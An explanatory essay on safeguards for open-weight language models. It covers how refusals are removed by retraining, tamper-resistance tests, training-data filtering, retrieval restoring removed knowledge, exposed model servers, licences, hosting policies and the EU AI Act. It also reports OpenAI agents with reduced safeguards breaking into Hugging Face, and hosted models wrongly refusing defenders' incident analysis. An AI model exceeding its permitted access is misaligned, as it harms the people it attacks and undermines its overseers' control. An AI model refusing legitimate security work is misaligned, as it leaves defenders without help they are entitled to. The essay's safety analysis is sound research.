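Harmful requests, however, won't divide between filtered and unfiltered copies as ordinary ones do. People who ask a dangerous question by accident or on impulse will probably use whatever chatbot is at hand, which may well have a filter. People who plan to do harm have a reason to choose a copy without one. A single average would overstate the protection against determined users and understate it for everyone else.

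### What a customer of the pharmacy can and cannot do

The pharmacy's customers can't switch off the chatbot's filters, because the filters run on the chain's computers. Downloading the underlying open model gives a customer no more access to those computers than downloading a public database program gives access to a bank's accounts.

A customer can download the model the pharmacy chain uses and run it at home without filters, so the chain's filters can't keep the model's knowledge from someone with suitable hardware. But the copy doesn't come with the chain's leaflets, customer records or ability to place an order, and nobody will mistake its answers for the pharmacy's advice. The chain's safety layers can still protect these resources and the advice it gives. The chain should therefore judge its filters by whether they keep harmful answers and actions out of its own service, not by whether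 the same text is available elsewhere.

This changes if the operator mistakenly exposes the model server to the internet. Ollama's local interface requires no login, so strangers who reach it can use the installed models and also add, copy or create others, as Cornelißen explains. If the pharmacy made this mistake, strangers could bypass the application code that calls the filters. The filters would still work for customers and their logs would look normal, but anyone who connected directly would be using the model without the filters.

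The pharmacy should let only its own application connect to the model server and test this restriction from outside its network. It should run this test along with the classifier tests, because measuring recall would not reveal whether anything else can reach the server.

An exposed server also lets hostile users run a model without a powerful computer of their own, while the server's owner pays for the electricity. The Hacker News describes a criminal business, identified by Pillar Security, that searched for unprotected model servers, checked the quality of their responses and resold access at a discount. More than 48% of the servers that SentinelLABS and Censys found also advertised support for tools that can do things like run code or contact other systems. The owners had not necessarily connected any tools, but a stranger who can trigger real actions is a bigger problem than one who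 can only generate text.

### What the layers still do

For companies that build products, add-on layers remain the most practical way to adapt a general model to a particular service. The number of such companies is likely to grow. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, partly to save money. A company that switches from a hosted closed model may not notice that it has given up the filters its supplier ran. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise such companies to use access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight in addition to filters. Rate limits and access restrictions are useful partly because they don't depend on understanding the text.

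There is also a strong case for filters that prevent accidental harmful output, because people who don't want such output have no reason to remove them. Schools that run an open model for their pupils and parents who set one up for a child control the software, but they are responsible for the children who use it and want the filter to work.

Filters can plausibly deter unskilled misuse when they are already running, and the UK AI Security Institute lists protection against unsophisticated users as one of their benefits. But an unskilled user who downloads a model without a filter has nothing to disable. Most people with few computer skills will use an application that someone else packaged, so whether they get a filter depends largely on the packager's defaults.

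An early example is Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. When Stability AI released its weights in August 2022, the accompanying software included a safety classifier that blacked out images it classified as sexual. The classifier was on by default, but the image model worked without it, and people who ran their own copies could leave it out. It presumably spared many users sexual images they hadn't asked for.

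The classifier did not prevent serious abuse of open image models in general. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Further training had changed those models, so the missing filter only partly explains the abuse. This history also doesn't show how many users kept the classifier on.

Developers can still make the safer choice easier by supplying a tested filter, turning it on by default in their published software and reporting results for the model with and without it. When Reuters asked about misuse of open models, Meta pointed to the protection tools it offers developers, according to Newsmax. Microsoft said its evaluations before release consider self-hosted and internet-exposed models. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance told Reuters that laboratories aren't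 responsible for every later misuse but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms and provide tools and guidance.

Supplying a filter meets part of that duty, but it would be a poor reason to publish a model that the developer considered too dangerous to release without one.

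## What safety remains in the weights after the layers are gone

An open-weight model with no filter around it may still fail to give a harmful answer, either because the developer's safety training makes it refuse or because the developer left the relevant information out of the training data. Researchers need to test refusals and knowledge separately, because a modified copy can lose nearly all its refusals without losing knowledge.

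### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two in one score:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = score of the modified copy − score of the released model

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge that is also useful for making weapons or attacking computers. The researchers take the model's answer from the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D, even if it would have written a refusal, so that refusals aren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

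Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.70 and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its score, accuracy times compliance rate, is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If someone modifies a copy so that it complies with 95%, the score rises to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, an increase of 0.63. The model has learned nothing new, so the whole increase comes from capability that was already in the published file.

This table gives the results for biology in Meta's Llama 3 family, with the same kind of modification at every size.

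| Model size | Accuracy | Compliance, released | Compliance, modified | Score, released | Score, modified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

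The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. It dips at 70 billion parameters only because that model already complied with 18% of the requests when Meta released it. A small gap can therefore mean that the model was unsafe before anyone modified it. A clearer example is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which complied with 75% of the biology requests as released, so its gap was only 0.03. The gap for the version with 72 billion parameters was 0.60. For a developer deciding whether to publish, the score of the modified copy is more informative than the gap.

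The score is only a rough proxy. It multiplies results from two different sets of questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will be too high if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Guessing also raises the score, because a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of the four-choice questions right and, with full compliance, would score about 0.25.

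A developer also can't count on the modification to ruin the model. After the modification in the table, the smallest Llama's answer quality on 100 harmless trivia questions fell from 80% to 58%, but the largest Llama's fell only from 97% to 92%. A different modification changed the Llama models' answer quality by no more than two points.

Operators can weaken refusals by accident. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 further examples that contained only safe answers, many of them refusals, its compliance with the biology requests rose from 0% to 86%. Other training settings might do less damage, but if the pharmacy chain trained its model on past customer conversations, it would need to test the refusals again before using the new version.

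### A test with terrorist requests

In October 2026, the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published a much larger test of refusals. It gave 134 models 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. According to The National, 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100, so it could fail after refusing every request but one. The score is more informative than the failure rate because it measures how consistently a model refuses and gives more weight to more dangerous subjects.

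Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 after being modified to remove its refusals. All 13 modified models in the test failed. Before modification, open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, so their original training was not unusually weak. Dombrowski and colleagues used different requests and found a similar change in Llama 3.1 8B, whose compliance rose from 0% to between 73% and 98%, depending on the modification.

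Even intact refusals depended heavily on how users described themselves. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for those who said they were safety researchers. A refusal rate measured only on openly hostile requests will therefore overstate how well a model resists a user who lies.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, which covers an earlier pilot of the same benchmark, distinguishes a model's disposition (whether it gives users what they ask for) from its uplift (how much its answers help someone do harm). The benchmark measures disposition. Tech Against Terrorism itself says the test doesn't show "whether a person could act on" an answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

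Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many modified models, told CBS News that a model without refusals shouldn't automatically count as harmful. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, advanced closed models mistook the investigation for an attack and refused to help, so staff used Chinese open-weight models instead. This is a fair objection to counting every refusal as a success, but a model's refusals can still disappear almost completely. Tech Against Terrorism reports that modified copies of popular models appear online within three days of release, so an unskilled user can download one instead of modifying a model themselves.

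### Safeguards trained to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods meant to make safeguards harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small update of the weights. When other researchers tested the best of these methods, it lasted only several hundred steps.

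Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to the same nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they looked for the settings that made answers most harmful without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. An automated judge rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 in its worst case, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with defences added by other research groups.

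The 10% limit keeps the result from being exaggerated. Without it, some models appeared very harmful but had lost abilities they would need to give practical help. Even with the limit, the judge rated how convincing an answer was, so a highly rated answer could still have had its facts wrong.

A worst-case score also doesn't show how much work it took to tamper with each model, and extra work could discourage some people. But current defences don't seem to add much work. The UK AI Security Institute says people can undo them in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues argue that retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make tampering take more work. Saad Hossain, who led the 21-model study, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences don't appear strong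 enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe if someone chooses to change it.

Much of this research assumes that the attacker retrains the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested cheaper forms of tampering that involve no training. One of its three models had safety-focused pretraining, and another had a "self-destructive" safeguard, meant to make the model useless to anyone who retrains it for harm. The rate of harmful responses still rose substantially. A developer who calls a model tamper-resistant should therefore specify which kinds of tampering it resisted and for how long.

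### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training tries to control what a model does with its knowledge. An alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and amount of training, so any difference between them should come from the filtering.

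The filter works like a moderation classifier, but it screens documents before training instead of messages afterwards. The first stage counts terms from a list of about 6,000 typical of the dangerous topics and flags documents that contain two or more. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase fell below this threshold and stayed in. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which flagged documents to remove.

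The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. A milder version used the classifier on the second set, which cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, so this version removed only 5.0% of that set.

Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. The effect of losing harmless text is harder to measure. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports no visible damage to unrelated abilities, although its plain-language summary mentions a slight decline in general knowledge with the strictest filter. The developer also has to choose the filter before training, because removing documents later means training the model again.

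Measuring ignorance turned out to be difficult. On the standard set of biology questions, a program that always chose the longest answer would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and they also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The best filtered models did no better than chance on that version. (The biology accuracies in the Llama table come from the same standard questions, so the smallest model's 57% may reflect less knowledge than it seems to.)

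### How long the ignorance lasts

The researchers then retrained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps, on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models learned some of it but still knew less than the unfiltered model did without retraining. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as resistant to retraining as the best defences that developers add after training.

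The comparison method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing, but it lost its effect after little retraining. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, with nothing about weapons, restored much of the suppressed knowledge, while the same text taught the filtered models nothing about the subject missing from their training data. A business that adapts a filtered model to its own work is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident, which makes filtering attractive for operators as well.

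O'Brien and colleagues make only limited claims about how much protection this gives. Someone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably continue for several thousand more at little extra cost. Finding good training material may be harder. The dataset and test used in this study cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover fairly harmless knowledge. Nobody has shown how much truly dangerous text it would take to retrain a filtered model. The experiment used small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and it tested one subject, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

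Filtering probably works better for some kinds of harm than others. When other groups removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime. Casper and colleagues add that some dangerous abilities are closely tied to useful ones. In cybersecurity, for example, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

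Tech Against Terrorism recommends that developers filter hazardous knowledge and known terrorist content from their training data. On this evidence, filtering could help against the organization's requests about making a toxin. It would probably do little against the request for help setting up a fake charity, because a model can work out a plausible answer from ordinary knowledge of charities and fraud.

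### How retrieval restores the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the questions, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt also contained the abstract with the answer.

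EleutherAI compares this second condition to RAG with perfect retrieval, so the retrieval component that makes a pharmacy's answers more accurate can also undo this safeguard. The chat models in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark had refusal training, which the documents helped overcome. The *Deep Ignorance* models had none, so the experiment on them shows what a model can understand rather than whether it would refuse a request.

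The test makes retrieval look easier than it would be in practice, because it always supplied the right passage. The researchers also asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand. The test doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine many papers into a workable plan, which is much harder than finding one stated fact.

Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt, which filtering alone could not achieve. But no combination of safeguards that the researchers tried withstood retraining and supplied documents together, and a hostile user with their own copy of the model can use both attacks.

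On a hosted service, an operator could use the same weakness to give sensitive knowledge only to users it trusts, such as hospital researchers. It would run a filtered model for everyone and connect a collection of specialist documents for those users alone. The model would lack that knowledge unless the operator's software supplied it. This works only while the operator controls the documents.

### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

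OpenAI got less encouraging results with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company filtered its training data for hazardous content and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. They compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without halving the biology data. With both models trained to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

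This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less directly than it seems to. The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the collection, and half of a large collection still contains a lot of biology. The same fact also tends to appear in many documents.

| Share of such documents removed | Chance that at least one of the ten remains |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 10% |

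These figures are only illustrative, because a model usually needs to see a fact more than once to learn it and a real filter's mistakes are not independent. But they show why removing half the documents could leave nearly all the knowledge in place, while a filter with very high recall could make a large difference. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

The comparison with o4-mini is also less controlled than their experiment, because the two OpenAI models differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues, who discuss both results, conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend on how the developer does it. They also note that developers seldom publish how much data they removed, which makes such disagreements hard to settle. Readers can therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered the training data unless someone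 also tests the finished model's knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Wallace and colleagues also tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI then trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, and did not release them.

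The model's refusals gave almost no protection in this test. Further training brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving its general abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the modified version scored higher than the human experts. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this ability.

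Lack of ability held up better as a safeguard, at least for that model at that time. In biology, the modified version did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, found the two roughly equal on average across its tests. In cybersecurity, extra training barely helped, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the "High" level in either field. In biology, that level means giving beginners meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

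Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. This agrees with the open-book result in *Deep Ignorance*. A worst-case test without a search tool could seriously underestimate what a self-hosted model can do.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored as well or nearly as well, and the company considered the added risk small. But Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the hostile training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the others could become. They also warn that if each release is compared with the one before, a series of small increases in capability could eventually cross a dangerous threshold without any single release appearing to matter.

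The tests date from August 2025, and their conclusions apply to one model, the attacks that OpenAI tried and the tools available then. Better search tools or training methods could later make the same weights more useful to an attacker.

### What can stand in for a filter

Refusal training can replace more of a filter's function in some models than in others. As released, Llama 3.1 8B answered 0% of the biological weapons requests in the Safety Gap tests, while Qwen 2.5 7B answered 43%. With ordinary users, an unmodified copy of Llama may refuse much of what an input filter would block among openly dangerous requests. Qwen would need a filter even on a service whose users mean no harm.

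| Job of an external filter | Can refusal training do it? | Can missing knowledge do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a plainly harmful request to an unmodified copy | Often, but models differ widely | Only on subjects the developer filtered out |
| Withhold a harmful answer found in a supplied document | Sometimes, though retrieval can weaken refusals | No |
| Enforce the operator's own rules | Only where they match the developer's | No |
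| Catch a wrong dose given in good faith | No | No |
| Adapt to a new threat after release | Only in a new version | Only in a new version |

The pharmacy chain therefore still needs both its filters. Meta and Alibaba didn't train their models on the chain's rules about prescription medicines. A model that knows little about dangerous biology would remove one concern, but would be no better at checking whether a customer's tablets contain the same ingredient as her cold remedy.

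Safeguards built into the weights are best judged by how much they slow down a hostile user who has their own copy of the model. Refusals may delay that user by only minutes, or not at all if a copy with the refusals removed is already online. If the model lacks the knowledge the user wants, they may have to find the right material and possibly retrain the model. That could be a serious obstacle for someone without expertise, but much less of one for a well-funded group.

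Developers can check this before release by testing a modified copy with search switched on.

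## Licences, platforms and laws that try to keep safeguards in place

A developer can attach legal conditions to a model before publishing it, websites can refuse to host altered copies, and governments can regulate the companies involved. These measures have most effect on people and companies that can be found and penalised, such as a pharmacy chain. An anonymous user running a copy at home may face no consequences.

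### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

A developer can attach conditions to the licence that lets others copy and use its model. Under the NVIDIA Open Model License, last modified in October 2025, users automatically lose their rights if they disable, bypass or weaken a safety guardrail "contained in the Model", unless they have "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case" (NVIDIA, 2025).

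The licence defines "Model" broadly, to include the weights, software, configuration files and documentation that NVIDIA shares under it. The clause could therefore cover both refusal training and a filter that comes in the same package. It also mentions guardrail "hyperparameters", which would probably include a filter's threshold. But a business that downloads only a chat model, without a separate guard model, hasn't disabled anything, so the clause doesn't seem to cover the most common way of ending up without a filter.

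In other cases the clause may be stricter than a business expects, because it covers reducing a guardrail's efficacy and doesn't mention intent. Dombrowski and colleagues found that further training can weaken refusals even when the examples are safe. If the pharmacy chain adapted a model under this licence, it could therefore lose its rights without noticing. Moderation classifiers before and after the model would be the obvious replacement, but it's unclear whether a court would consider them "substantially similar" to refusal training.

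NVIDIA left the clause out of its newer licences, the Nemotron Open Model License of December 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement of April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Both licences are "irrevocable" and end only if the user sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model. Neither includes the older licence's requirement to follow NVIDIA's terms on trustworthy AI. Operators therefore have to check which licence came with their model.

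### Other developers' terms

Meta told CBS News that its use policy for Llama 3.1 prohibits harmful or illegal uses. Meta's policies for later Llama models also forbid deliberately removing safety measures. Google's policy for Gemma 3 forbids attempts to bypass safety filters, but Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no such rule.

| Licence or terms | Rule about removing safeguards | Consequence |
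|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Model License (October 2025) | Allowed only with a similar replacement | Rights end automatically |
| Nemotron licence (December 2025) | None | None |
| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement (April 2026) | None | None |
| Meta's later Llama models | Forbidden | Meta may end the licence |
| Google's Gemma 3 | Forbidden | Google may restrict use |
| Google's Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | None | None |

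There is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for removing a safeguard, although altered copies of Llama and Gemma are easy to find. The maker of one program that removes refusals told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models and had downloaded those models 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). These are his own figures, and one person can download many models, but developers who wanted to enforce their terms could easily find cases to pursue.

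Licensors would have great trouble finding someone who alters a copy of a model in private. A guardrail clause is more useful between businesses. A hospital that buys a chatbot can ask the supplier which licence applies and what replaced any safeguard it removed. A supplier that has broken the clause risks losing the contract as well as its right to use the model.

### What Hugging Face forbids

Most people who want an altered model download one that somebody else has made, so the websites that host models have some influence. The largest, Hugging Face, can remove content and suspend or close accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks the company's terms. ConductAtlas also lists a duty for Australian users to take steps, before uploading a model, to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

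Hugging Face's policy also restricts malicious code and content designed to damage or break into computer systems. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, the company can also moderate other content if developments in machine learning create new risks. It could presumably use that power against models that don't refuse requests. The site hosts thousands of these models, so the company apparently hasn't treated the absence of refusals as a violation in itself so far.

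GitHub, which hosts software, bases its rule on what a project is for. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. Reviewers consider context, including how a project is configured and marketed. This leaves room for research, but a general-purpose model without refusals, uploaded with a bland description, doesn't clearly break the rule.

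Reports about image models suggest that even clear rules can go unenforced. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had organised to copy these models from Civitai, another hosting site, after Civitai banned them under pressure from payment processors. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that prolific uploaders' accounts were still active at the time of publication. Hugging Face replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and invited reports of specific examples.

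eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, likewise notes both the company's statement that it removes offending models and reports of harmful uploads. None of this measures how much Hugging Face has removed. A fair assessment would need the number of reports, the time staff took to act on them and how often the same files came back.

### Why the counts of altered models differ

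In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. Other counts are much lower. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number at over 6,000 for May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and Transformer later reported more than 6,500 tagged models for July.

The lower figures cover models labelled as altered by one method, while the higher one covers any repository whose owner advertises missing safeguards, whatever the method. But that difference can't easily explain the whole gap. According to research cited by NPR, models altered by that one method outnumbered those altered in other ways, so the total in May would be roughly 12,000 at most.

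Some of the rest may be growth between May and late September, and some may be duplication. A repository is a folder of files, and the same altered model can appear in several, compressed for different computers or copied by different users. If each of 6,000 models appeared in about five repositories, they would account for 30,000 repositories. A search for words like "uncensored" may also find models that never had refusals or still have most of them.

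For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj examined 8,608 repositories to identify altered models. This figure is easy to mistake for a rival estimate.

All these counts concern changes to the weights, so they can't show how many models run without a moderation classifier.

The counts also depend on uploaders labelling their models honestly. If Hugging Face banned every model advertised as lacking safeguards, as Tech Against Terrorism proposes, some uploaders would leave and others would change the description. The ban would make such models harder for unskilled users to find, which is a benefit, but it would also make them harder for researchers to find. A platform could test uploads instead of reading labels, but it would have to decide how low a refusal rate is too low and what to do about original models that fall below it.

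Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that recommendations from Tech Against Terrorism were "incompatible with open research". NPR's interviewees mention legitimate uses for altered models, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks. A platform could limit the most capable altered models to users who identify themselves, but anyone who got a copy could pass it on.

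### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places most duties on the companies that provide AI models and systems. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if they make the weights and certain other information public. None of these duties requires a provider to supply a filter or train the model to refuse.

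The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is below the threshold, and about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for one with 405 billion, which is above it. Under Article 55, the provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Providers that release their models openly are not exempt. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

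A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, providers should use safeguards that still work when people try to defeat them, including by retraining the model, and should take account of how they release it. The code lists filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. But users of an open-weight model can leave a filter out, so a filter alone could hardly meet that standard. The provider would need safeguards in the weights or evidence that the model isn't dangerous without them. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that they do.

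The rules are much weaker for people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the model with 70 billion parameters, that threshold is about 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The Irish Times reports that the Financial Times removed the guardrails from Llama 3.3, which is the same size, in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Even a machine that did 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform only 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> in ten minutes, less than a millionth of the threshold.

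That threshold makes sense for a business adapting a model to its own leaflets, which shouldn't have to do the same paperwork as a large developer. But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the change affects safety.

Under the EU AI Act, businesses that build or deploy a chatbot have duties that depend on its use, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act does not generally require a moderation classifier, but a high-risk use needs risk management, which might include one. The deployer's duties don't apply to someone using a model for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If that person uses it to plan a crime, ordinary criminal law applies to what they do, whether or not they removed a filter.

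### The open-weights letter and its critics

The 2026 dispute began with a possible American crackdown on Chinese models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A week later, a group of technology companies published a letter in favour of open weights (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development*. OpenAI and Google joined late, and Anthropic did not sign.

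Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement, compares open weights with open-source software, which runs much of the internet and is used by the US military. Outsiders can study and improve such software, but they may not notice when a closed system fails. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, NVIDIA adds that defenders need advanced models they can inspect and run themselves, especially during an attack. It accepts that people can misuse open models but argues that closed ones carry the same kinds of risk.

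The comparison between open models and other software holds better for finding faults than for fixing them. When programmers fix a flaw in a web server, the server's owners want the update because the flaw endangers them. But a hostile user has no reason to replace a model that answers dangerous questions with one that refuses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement published by Anthropic. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes banning open weights as a category. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, he argues, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. (NVIDIA's guardrail clause has the same limitation.)

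He is more concerned about more capable models, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to open weights and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He also rejects the assumption that broad access will help defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

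Both sides have money at stake. Axios notes that NVIDIA benefits when more models create demand for its chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to list its shares. These interests are a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. OpenAI signed the letter even though it mostly sells closed models.

By August, the argument had widened to regulation in general. David Sacks, a White House adviser who supports open weights, accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Kahn (2026) replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

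### When filters blocked the defenders

Both sides have drawn on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker using leading language models hosted by other companies. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and any stolen passwords stayed on the company's systems.

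This is probably the best example of a false positive with serious consequences. Security teams are especially likely to encounter such errors because they work with real attack code. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

The case doesn't show that models should have no safeguards. Hugging Face doesn't report altering GLM-5.2, and it says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hosted services could solve part of the problem by giving verified investigators less restricted access, but the data would still have to leave the investigators' computers.

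OpenAI later traced the break-in to its own models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards in an internal test, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The episode is therefore better evidence that a developer can lose control of a closed model than that open weights are hard to control, although Axios calls it a live test of Amodei's argument about open weights.

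### How capable is too capable

The main participants in the public dispute over open weights are closer in their views than they appear. Amodei doesn't want a ban, the letter's signatories accept that open weights carry risks, and even Tech Against Terrorism says it isn't asking for an end to open releases. They disagree about how capable a model can be before releasing it with removable safeguards becomes unacceptable.

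Deciding whether to release a model openly is easy if it could do little harm without its safeguards. Removing them might lead to offensive text or bad advice, but the benefits of open release are large. At the other extreme, the Combating Terrorism Center asks whether a model with dangerous abilities and no robust guardrails should be released at all. Amodei wants tests to settle whether an open model is too risky, but a test result has to be compared with a limit, and neither his statement nor the letter's general case for openness includes one.

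One argument for caution near that limit is that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after publishing it. A developer who withholds a model for a year and then finds it safe has lost a year's research and business but can still publish it.

Supporters of open weights can reply that withholding a model achieves little if a similar one is already available, and that it deprives defenders of a tool while determined attackers use something else. The strength of both arguments depends on the subject. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses, sometimes within days. Repair is much slower in biology, so a limit that seems reasonable for cybersecurity could be too permissive for biology.

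Any limit should apply to a modified copy of the model with search switched on, as in OpenAI's worst-case tests. Regulators would also need to specify how much more help a model may give than existing models do, measured from a fixed baseline.
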